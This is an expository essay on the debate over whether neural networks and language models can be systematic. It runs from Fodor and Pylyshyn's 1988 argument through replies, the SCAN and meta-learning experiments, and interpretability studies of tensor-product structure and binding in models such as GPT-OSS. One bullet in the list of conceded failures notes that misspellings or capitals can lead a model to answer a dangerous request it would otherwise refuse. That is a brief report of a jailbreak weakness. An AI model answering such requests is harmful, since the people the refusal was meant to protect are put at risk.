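Anyone who understands "cats chase dogs" also understands "dogs chase cats", but a RAAM network that has learned to encode the first sentence may fail on the second. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used contrasts like this to argue that the mind is not a connectionist network. They call the human ability *systematicity*, meaning that anyone who can think or understand one arrangement of parts can also think or understand its rearrangements.

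### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with their opponents that the mind has states that represent the world, and that a network of neurons could run a classical program. The two sides disagree about the representations themselves. On the classical view, a complex representation contains simpler ones as parts, and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. A single rule can then turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however long P is.

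They contrast this with a tiny network in which one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The network draws the correct inference, but the node for "A and B" doesn't contain the node for "A". Only the labels are related that way, and the network would run the same without them.

The argument then has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that cats chase dogs can think that dogs chase cats, and the same holds for other thoughts.
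2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that mental processes are sensitive to the positions.
4. A connectionist network has only nodes and the causal links between them. Its representations have no parts of this kind.
5. A network therefore either fails to explain systematicity or implements a classical symbol system, in which case it adds nothing to the theory of how people think.

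In support of the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect that animals don't either. If you can teach an animal to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expect you can also teach it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question.

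Reasoning is systematic too. Anyone who can infer "Tom slept" from "Tom and Ann slept" can also infer it from "Tom, Ann and Sue slept". A network could easily have the links for one inference and lack those for the other. Whether it can drop a conjunct could even depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it acquired the premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss an older argument from *productivity*, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If a Turing machine runs out of memory, it needs only a longer tape, and its program stays the same. Adding units to a network changes its connections, which makes it a different machine. Rumelhart and McClelland had replied that human productivity is overrated, because people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate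 the rat", which is just as recursive. They still left the question of productivity open and relied on systematicity, which requires no claims about infinity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's remarks about memory do not fit current language models well. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a longer text gives it more memory without changing its connections, up to the longest text it can handle. It can also write down intermediate results and read them later, much as a Turing machine uses its tape. The written text is itself a symbol structure, as a classicist may point out, but it is outside the network, like the pencil and paper that Fodor and Pylyshyn mention as an aid to human performance.

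### Do networks lack structure?

The fourth step was doubtful even at the time. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) object that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main difference between the two camps.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, finds a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They begin with a network that has one node per concept, show that it cannot represent structure, and claim that replacing each node with a pattern over many units changes nothing. If that were correct, no network could represent structure. But everyone in the debate accepts that a network can implement a Turing machine, which can represent structure, and the argument would apply to those networks too.

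Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves from general principles that life cannot arise on any planet. When someone points out that Earth has life, she replies that her proof must then apply to all the other planets. But she needs a reason for exempting Earth, and that reason may exempt other planets as well.

For networks, Chalmers thinks the reason is that a representation can appear in different positions. If each word always has the same node, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" activate the same three nodes, so the network can't tell them apart. On a Turing machine's tape, a symbol can appear on any square. A distributed code can do something similar by giving *cats* a different pattern in each role, as tensor products and RAAM do.

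The argument can also be read as covering every non-classical system, whether or not it is a network. This reading exempts classical implementations from the start. But Chalmers objects that the third step then assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that only classical parts can explain systematicity.

### Symbols as approximations

Smolensky (1988) argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that a network can have structure without merely implementing a symbol system. In his account, the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and a concept is a pattern over many of these features. The network satisfies many soft constraints at once. At a coarser level of description, its behaviour looks like the application of rules to symbols, but that description is only approximate, just as Newtonian mechanics only approximates quantum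 mechanics.

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, explains that one account implements another only if the higher-level account is a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. A Pascal program meets this standard because it leaves out nothing that matters about the computation. If Smolensky is right, a symbolic theory of thought doesn't meet it and is merely an approximation, because people's behaviour will depart from the rules in ways that only the lower level can explain.

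A concept therefore has no fixed pattern. Smolensky suggested finding the vector for *coffee* by subtracting the pattern for "can without coffee" from the pattern for "can with coffee". Doing the same with a man instead of a can would produce a somewhat different vector. The patterns for *coffee* share only a family resemblance.

Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. If the two meanings are merely similar, someone has to specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion. Both relations being transitive isn't enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply anything about the relative speed of turtles and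 Ferraris.

This is a good objection to relying on similarity alone, but a network can do more than compare patterns. A clean-up memory like Plate's would replace both versions of "slower than" with one stored vector, so the network could draw the inference. It would then be relying on exact identity, which is one of the things a classical symbol provides. So the inference does seem to require something very like a symbol where the network combines the two premises, but not throughout the system.

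### Are the parts of a tensor product really there?

Tensor products were a clearer test case, because they represent exactly who chases whom. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin attacked them in 1990. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their definition, which says that an expression is a classical constituent of a larger one only if it is "tokened", or physically present, whenever the larger one is. CATS meets this condition in the list (CATS, CHASE, DOGS) because the list contains it.

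The tensor product in the earlier example does not contain the vectors it was built from. *Cats* was (2, 1) and *dogs* was (0, 3), but neither appears in the matrix for cats chasing dogs, [[2, 2], [4, −2]]. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the constituents are not really there, so they can't cause anything and no process can be sensitive to them. Aydede points out that they offer this as a claim about the actual world rather than a truth of logic, and support it with little more than the question of how else such a process could work.

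If we change the sign of the second column, we get [[2, −2], [4, 2]], the matrix for dogs chasing cats. The same operation works for any two animals, because it turns the subject role (1, 1) into the object role (1, −1) and vice versa. It leaves the fillers unchanged and never extracts either word. A process can therefore be sensitive to structure even if the parts are not physically present.

Whether the parts are present also depends on the choice of role vectors. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix is [[2, 0], [1, 3]], and its columns are *cats* and *dogs*. Multiplying by a fixed matrix converts one version into the other, and changing a later layer's weights can compensate for this, so that the two networks give the same output for every input. It would be odd to say that *cats* has causal power in one network but not in the other.

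Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. For example, (4, 2) is the sum of (2, 1) and (2, 1), but also of (4, 0) and (0, 2). Guarini replied that the same is true of written sentences. "Jack loves Jill" could be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine avoids this because it is designed to split at the spaces, and a tensor product network likewise has particular roles built into its connections.

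### Structure without concatenation

These cases fit the distinction between concatenative and functional composition. van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, a forerunner of his better-known 1990 article, illustrates functional composition with a numbering scheme that Kurt Gödel invented for logic. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. The number for "not P" is

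2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The number 1944 is 2³ × 3⁵. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so a program can always recover the exponents 3 and 5 from 1944. The number therefore represents a structure whose parts are 3 and 5, even though neither digit occurs in it.

van Gelder concludes that connectionists can have compositional representations without accepting the classical theory. Aydede draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case. In his view, the classical theory makes only two demands: representations must have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and processes must be sensitive to that syntax. A vector that satisfies both is a classical representation, however it is laid out, because layout is a matter of implementation.

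Van Gelder's reading of the 1988 paper is the better one. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that symbol structures correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and that a complex expression literally contains its parts. But their arguments don't require claims this strong. People's ability to understand rearranged sentences is no reason to think that the brain stores a sentence's parts side by side. If a connectionist model meets Aydede's two demands, whether to call it classical is largely a matter of terminology.

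### From active to passive in one step

It was still unclear in 1990 whether a network could *learn* to process structure without first unpacking it. Chalmers tested this in an experiment published that year, using sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John".

1. There were five possible fillers each for the subject, the verb and the object, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Each word had a local code of 13 units.
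2. A RAAM network with 39 inputs, 13 hidden units and 39 outputs learned to compress three items at a time into 13 numbers. Used repeatedly, it encoded a whole sentence, with its grammatical structure, as a single vector of 13 numbers. It learned all 250 sentences.
3. A second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, learned to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for the corresponding passive one. Its training used 75 of the 125 pairs.
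4. Chalmers gave the second network the other 50 active sentences and used the RAAM network to decode its answers.

All 50 answers were correct. Training in the opposite direction, from passive to active, worked equally well. The second network never received the individual words or produced them as an intermediate step. It had not just memorised the pairs, because it also transformed the 50 new sentences correctly. This refutes the claim that a process can be sensitive only to parts that are physically present.

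The experiment is less convincing as evidence that networks generalise the way people do, because the encoder had already seen all 250 sentences and only the transformation was new. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the encoder generalised poorly when Chalmers trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this to the codes chosen for the words and reports perfect generalisation with better ones.

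The training set was also large for the task. For each subject and verb, it contained an average of three of the five possible sentences. Chalmers concedes that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive, and says he didn't intend the network as a model of learning.

In 1994 the computer scientist Robert Hadley proposed a stricter test called strong systematicity. To pass, a network must handle a word in a grammatical position where the word never occurred during training. A child who has encountered a new noun only as an object can immediately use it as a subject. Hadley examined six connectionist models, including those of Chalmers, Pollack and Smolensky, and found that none had clearly passed the test.

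### Possible or inevitable?

Fodor and McLaughlin had another reply. They were willing to suppose that someone could wire a network to represent "dogs chase cats" whenever it can represent "cats chase dogs". But the same architecture would also allow a network that can represent "cats chase dogs" only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. They argued that systematicity is a law in people, and that a theory has to explain why it *must* hold. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already demanded a mechanism by which nature produces only systematic minds, and said that classical architecture was the only known mechanism.

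Chalmers answers that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, but that doesn't make human systematicity an accident. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably leads to the right kind of wiring. Chalmers admitted that connectionists had no account of this, and neither did anyone else. Guarini instead defines the architecture more narrowly. Connectionism in general doesn't guarantee systematicity, but if a network built to form tensor products from a given set of fillers and roles can represent one arrangement of them, it can also represent the others.

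The classical side also has trouble meeting the demand for a law. A programmer can easily write a Lisp program that accepts a list only if its first item is CATS. This program would manipulate symbols, but it would accept "cats chase dogs" and reject "dogs chase cats". When Fodor and Pylyshyn explain why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", they assume a grammar in which "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases that can go in either position. A grammar with separate classes for subjects and objects would be just as classical. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later made this kind of objection at length.

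Neither classical symbols nor vector embeddings guarantee systematicity without something further, such as the right grammar or the right history of learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that connectionists needed to explain systematicity, but classical architecture did not fully explain it either.

The two sides never reached agreement. Lars Niklasson and van Gelder noted in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether any model proposed since 1988 had met the challenge. Fodor rejected Smolensky's claim to have solved the problem in principle in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). McLaughlin was still defending the challenge two decades after it appeared, in *Systematicity redux* (2009), against critics who denied that thought is systematic or said they did not understand the claim.

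### The SCAN test

By then, philosophers had worked through most of the conceptual arguments, but they lacked a good measurement of what networks learn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 20,900 commands in a small fragment of English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump twice after walk" becomes WALK JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were standard for language tasks before transformers.

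| Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent of the commands | The other 20 per cent | Over 99% |
| Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take more | About 21% |
| All commands without "jump", and "jump" on its own | "Jump twice", "jump and walk" and so on | About 1% |

The networks had learned what "twice" does to "walk", "run" and "look", and they had learned what "jump" means, but they could not combine the two. This failure is close to the one Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. It had been easy to miss because when the training commands are a random sample, as in the first row, almost every test command closely resembles one the network has already seen.

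When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" instead of "jump", accuracy was about 90 per cent. The action of turning left still occurred in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to combine it with other actions. Accuracy depended on whether an item had appeared in combinations during training, which is roughly Hadley's point.

SCAN is now of historical interest. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a large language model 14 examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. The model got at least 99 per cent of the commands right, including the long ones. This is good evidence of what such a model can do with written intermediate steps, but weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because the model had already trained on a vast amount of text and code.

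### Practice in being systematic

In 2023 Lake and Baroni returned to the question with a form of *meta-learning* aimed directly at systematicity. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. They also tested people on the same problem, which most earlier work had not done.

The task used an invented language. Words such as "dax" and "wif" stood for coloured circles, and other words acted as functions. If "dax" is red and "wif" is green, then "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. The 25 participants were not told what the words meant. They saw 14 examples and then had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions, some of which combined several functions.

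The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 such problems, each with a different randomly generated grammar. A word that meant "red" in one problem could mean "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings did not help. The network had to infer each meaning from that problem's examples and apply it in new combinations. Its weights did not change while it solved the test problem.

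People's answers matched the rules 81 per cent of the time, and the network's matched them 82 per cent of the time. In another test, people guessed the outputs for seven made-up instructions without any examples. Of 29 participants, 17 followed the same three habits throughout: they gave each word one circle, kept the circles in the order of the words, and used different colours for different words. The network followed all three in 65 per cent of its attempts.

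The resemblance to people is a little less impressive than it looks from these figures, because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like errors into the training answers. The systematic behaviour is the more important result, since the network has an ordinary architecture and no built-in symbols or rules. The same kind of practice also cut the error rate on the "jump" problem in SCAN to below 1 per cent.

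But the network improved only at the kinds of generalisation it had practised. It failed every SCAN test command that needed a longer sequence than any in training. A program that had SCAN's rules would handle the longer sequences too.

The study partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a non-classical mechanism that produces systematic behaviour. A classicist can object that the network got its systematicity from a program with explicit rules, which generated all 100,000 grammars and which the network learned to imitate. Children are in a similar position, since the language they hear is already systematic. Learning from systematic examples explains how systematicity could pass from one generation to the next, but not how it began. Connectionists would have to explain its origin separately, for instance by arguing that languages with reusable parts are easier to learn and therefore more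 likely to survive.

### The human standard

Lake also co-wrote, with Griffiths and three others, the 2025 article on the fate of symbols in an era of advanced networks. They argue that networks now meet the behavioural standards by which psychologists once credited people with symbols. They group the evidence under compositionality, productivity and *inductive biases*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another.

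Griffiths and colleagues' evidence for compositionality is partly informal. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in its training. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Language models are also increasingly fluent in programming languages, which are clearly symbol systems. The researchers add that, in conversation, these models don't seem to have the patchy understanding that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

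Researchers have measured GPT-2's productivity, its capacity to produce new sentences. About 67 per cent of the sentences it generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares, and it produces new sequences of words at a rate similar to human writers. Some of this novelty could come from errors such as "the dog are barking", but its new sentences are mostly grammatical. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

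Unlimited productivity is harder to show. Many networks fail on sequences longer than those they trained on, as in SCAN. Griffiths and colleagues think at least some of these failures should be interpreted the way linguists interpret people's failures on deeply nested sentences, as a result of limited memory rather than a limited grammar. This seems fair where errors increase gradually with length. It fits the 2023 network less well, because getting every longer command wrong doesn't look like the effect of limited memory on an otherwise competent system.

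The case for inductive biases rests mainly on meta-learning. After suitable practice, a network can learn a formal language from a few examples, a task that once seemed to require built-in symbolic rules. Without such practice, networks learn inefficiently. A child hears roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears have much weaker linguistic abilities.

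Griffiths and colleagues concede other failures as well:

- Misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.
- The statistics of the training data can interfere with reasoning that should depend only on form.
- Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, or fail when a prompt combines many attributes or asks for something very unusual.
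- Fluent new sentences may be false, so productivity in grammar doesn't carry over fully to meaning.

Attaching properties to the wrong objects is the old binding problem of the red circle and the blue triangle. Sensitivity to capital letters is perhaps more damaging to the case for systematicity, because it means that a model treats two sentences differently even though they have the same words in the same order.

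People aren't perfectly systematic either. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. In the study with the invented language, nearly a fifth of people's answers broke the rules. Griffiths and colleagues report that meta-trained networks predict the variety of human answers in such tasks better than purely symbolic models do. This favours Smolensky's view that rules are approximations. Classicists usually reply that people know the rules but make mistakes in applying them. To make that reply testable, they would have to predict which mistakes people make.

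Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour once thought to require symbolic processing is no longer good evidence for it, because networks without designed symbols behave in similar ways. They don't argue that people lack symbols, and they stress that these networks learn from language, code and mathematics, all products of symbol systems.

A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can accept all the behavioural findings and still argue, as the other half of their dilemma allows, that successful networks have learned to implement a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues leave this possibility open. Systematic behaviour can't prove that language models lack classical symbols if it can't prove that people have them.

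## Do trained language models build symbolic structure inside their vectors?

Behaviour can't show whether a language model uses symbols, but researchers can look inside the model. They can read every vector it computes, change one, and run the rest of the computation with the changed vector. In 1990, Smolensky thought learning methods were too weak for a network to acquire linguistic structure by itself. If a network ever did, he expected that explaining how would require an analysis like his tensor products.

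McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky and Linzen, have now carried out such an analysis on current language models, using a method they call DISCOVER.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

DISCOVER tests whether a network's vectors have the form of a tensor product, although nobody designed the network that way. It has four steps:

1. The researchers propose fillers and roles for each input. For "cats chase dogs", these might be the three words in the roles of subject, verb and object.
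2. They fit the general formula from earlier, *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**, to the network's vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and **b** to make the results as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. For new inputs, they put the formula's vector in place of the network's and run the rest of the network as usual.
4. They count how often the output is still correct.

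Their first example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One half of the network turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half has to produce the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore record which letters were in the list and where. But there are several ways to describe where a letter is, and each gives a different set of roles. These are the roles for the list Q M Z C:

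| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right to left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Both directions | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

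McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network. With roles that count from both directions, the formula's vectors led to the correct output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in every copy. Counting only from right to left worked nearly as well. Counting only from left to right worked poorly, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter.

The poor result also shows that the formula can't imitate just any network. With left-to-right roles, for example, its vectors must satisfy

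**v**(Q M Z) − **v**(Q S) + **v**(V S) = **v**(V M Z)

because the contributions of Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. A network that stored each list in an arbitrary way would have no reason to obey this equation.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, including two kinds of transformer, on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Roles based on position counted from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent in the twelfth. The neighbour scheme always did worse, even though it has 729 roles and the two-way scheme has only 21, so the good fits aren't just due to having more numbers to adjust. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the order of the input doesn't matter, the scheme with no order also worked reasonably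 well.

### What a full stop stores

A language model computes a vector for each token at each layer, so it isn't obvious which vector, if any, represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors at the full stop, the first position where a left-to-right model has access to the complete sentence. They tested seven open models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

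They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy usually exceeded 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and 50 per cent for complex sentences. Only word-for-word matches counted as right.

McCoy and colleagues then fed vectors from the formula to the decoder. The decoder again reconstructed every simple sentence when the roles were subject, verb and object. For complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when they trained the decoder to produce a parse instead of the sentence. The full stop's vector therefore seems to store something closer to a list of words than to a syntax tree.

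### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A decoder can extract information that the language model never uses. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's vectors into one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in place of its own. They tested it on six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (in the passive, in the present tense and as a question). They replaced the vectors for the whole of each new problem, in all 25 layers, and kept the model's own vectors only for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same each time.

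The best roles were specific to each task. In these schemes, the vector for a token contains that token and all earlier ones, and each role combines the position of the contained token with the position of the vector. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains *spy* in a role that could be called "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun".

GPT-OSS did almost as well with these roles as with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the model's vectors combine information from several words. But in the three language tasks, roles based only on word order came close to the best result, so this test alone can't show that the model represents grammar.

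### Changing one part of a structure

Replacing a whole vector doesn't show that its parts matter separately. But a tensor product representation is a sum, so it should be possible to subtract one filler–role pair and add another. Take the invented vectors from earlier, *cats* = (2, 1), *dogs* = (0, 3), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, the matrix for cats chasing dogs is [[2, 2], [4, −2]]. To make the cats chase *birds* = (1, 2) instead, we subtract *dogs* as object and add *birds* as object:

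[[2, 2], [4, −2]] − [[0, 0], [3, −3]] + [[1, −1], [2, −2]] = [[3, 1], [3, −1]]

All four numbers change. Yet unbinding the subject still gives (2, 1), or *cats*, and unbinding the object now gives (1, 2), or *birds*.

In a trained network, McCoy and colleagues start from the network's own vector **v** and take only the correction from the formula:

**v**(cats chase dogs) − *W*(*dogs* ⊗ object) + *W*(*birds* ⊗ object) ≈ **v**(cats chase birds)

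If the network's vectors really have this structure, the rest of the network should respond as if it had read "cats chase birds".

To replace the spy with an astronaut in GPT-OSS's representation of "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues have to change the vectors at "spy" and at every later token, in every layer. Across the 31 types of edit they tried on GPT-OSS, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

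Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for *polite* as an adjective of the object and added the vector for *polite* as an adjective of the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would write about polite economists when asked to put the sentence in the present tense. Such edits worked for 98 per cent of adjectives, 96 per cent of relative clauses and 89 per cent of prepositional phrases.

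Correcting only the word's own vectors was almost enough to change a filler, but it worked much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mainly at the word, while information about its role is spread over the rest of the sentence. Changing a word's role therefore seems to require changing vectors across the sentence, whereas a Lisp program can move an item by changing a few pointers.

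McCoy and colleagues also checked whether such edits merely change a word's place in the line. Compare these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" makes it the eighth word instead of the fifth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase inside the object. If only word position mattered, the correction for one sentence would also work for the other. In the present-tense task, the right correction worked almost every time for sentences like these, and the wrong one almost never worked.

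The result was less clear for relative clauses. In the worst case, the two wrong corrections still worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time, so GPT-OSS seems to represent some positions partly by grammar and partly by word order.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

The formula could also fit well if the network had an unrelated vector for every combination of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula, such as C in third place in the letter lists. The formula can predict the right vector for that combination only if the network combines letters and places in a regular way.

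Without such regularity, one could at best put the familiar letters in their places and guess the order of the others. With *n* new combinations, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/*n*!, or one in six when there are three. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks. The clearest exception was GPT-OSS in arithmetic. In one check with two new combinations, the formula's accuracy was 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

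McCoy and colleagues confirmed the logic of the test on two networks they had built. One used tensor products, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each combination. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar combinations, but on new ones it fitted only the tensor-product network.

These results usually required adding a penalty that favours using fewer dimensions for the formula's fillers and roles. For three of the language models, accuracy on inputs with five new combinations was 0 without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The test is still valid, because the penalty gives the formula no information about the new combinations. But the failures without it show that a good fit on familiar inputs is poor evidence of systematic binding.

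The missing combinations were new only to the formula, since the networks had trained on the full range. Networks often do badly on combinations missing from their own training. Najoung Kim and Linzen reported in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular vectors only for the combinations it includes. For example, even if word2vec's vectors for *king*, *man*, *woman* and *queen* form a regular pattern, the vector for *queen* would have stayed at its random starting value if the word had been left out of the training text. A network can therefore have compositional representations without being able to extend them to new cases.

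### What a good fit leaves open

The researchers have to supply the roles. This suits arithmetic and artificial sentences, where they know which positions matter, but would be difficult for ordinary text. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues published an earlier version of DISCOVER that could infer possible roles automatically. McCoy and colleagues chose the supervised version so they could study how a network represents known structure without also having to discover the structure.

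A successful fit also doesn't identify the simplest structure that would work. If a network records only each letter's position from the left, a formula that includes positions from both ends can still fit perfectly, with the position from the right having no effect. A successful fit doesn't show how the network binds either, because circular convolution and the other main vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the same formula.

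DISCOVER does not explain how a network computes these vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow, and they don't claim that the networks multiply filler and role vectors. A short symbolic program could also solve their tasks perfectly, which is not true of most uses of language.

McCoy and colleagues think that the networks' symbolic structure is only approximate. One reason is that the edits failed about a tenth of the time. Another is that, in the tests on full stops, the decoder reconstructed complex sentences better from the formula's vectors than from the language models' real vectors, even though it had trained only on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 71 per cent on the real vectors and 96 per cent on the formula's. They conclude that the decoder had learned to rely on a structure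 that is noisy in the model and exact in the formula.

This is plausible, but the formula builds its vector from the correct list of words and positions, some of which the full stop's vector may have lost. Part of the improvement could therefore come from this added information.

Even so, other interpretability work already uses the idea. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls it the Tensor Product Representation hypothesis and uses it to derive and explain several existing methods for analysing networks.

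### Tags that mark what belongs together

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied how a model retrieves the right item to answer a question. Suppose the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. The paper proposed that the model gives Bob and Thailand the same tag, called a binding identifier, and finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

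They suggested that the model simply adds the tag to the word's vector, so that

**v**(France) = **f**_France + **b**₀ and **v**(Thailand) = **f**_Thailand + **b**₁

They estimated the difference **b**₁ − **b**₀ by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", which should exchange the countries' tags and make the model place Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Exchanging the two people's tags had the same effect. Exchanging both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, because the people's tags matched the countries' tags again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

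Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the identifiers often worked across tasks. For example, they took identifiers from a task about coloured shapes and used them in a task about three people and their countries. The model then answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 88 per cent using identifiers from the countries task itself and 33 per cent for guessing. But they found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

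Addition is enough here because each word has its own vector. A single vector for a whole sentence, like the one at the full stop, needs an operation beyond addition, such as the multiplication in a tensor product.

A binding identifier resembles a Lisp address because it connects two items without describing either. Sums and multiples of known identifiers often work as identifiers too. Unlike Lisp addresses, which stay distinct even when they are adjacent, binding identifiers must be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two of them close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between the two countries.

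One tag per person is not enough if a text gives several facts about each. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the cities lay roughly on a grid, with one direction for the person and the other for the relation, each numbered by order of mention. Berlin's cell was therefore "second person, second relation".

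Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by asking them to complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" while moving the vector for Berlin. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the vector was inside the correct cell and fell as it moved away. Disturbing the cities' vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

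### Position, name or pointer

If tags depend on order of mention, a model may lose track in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts to find out what a model relies on. Here is one of their examples:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

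They ran the model on both texts and copied the vector at the last token of the second into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows which kind of information that vector carried:

| Answer | What the model looked up in the first text |
|---|---|
| jam | the second pair, because Ann was in the second pair |
| ale | whatever goes with Ann |
| pie | the word "pie" itself, through a direct pointer to it |

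Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the positional signal were imprecise. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

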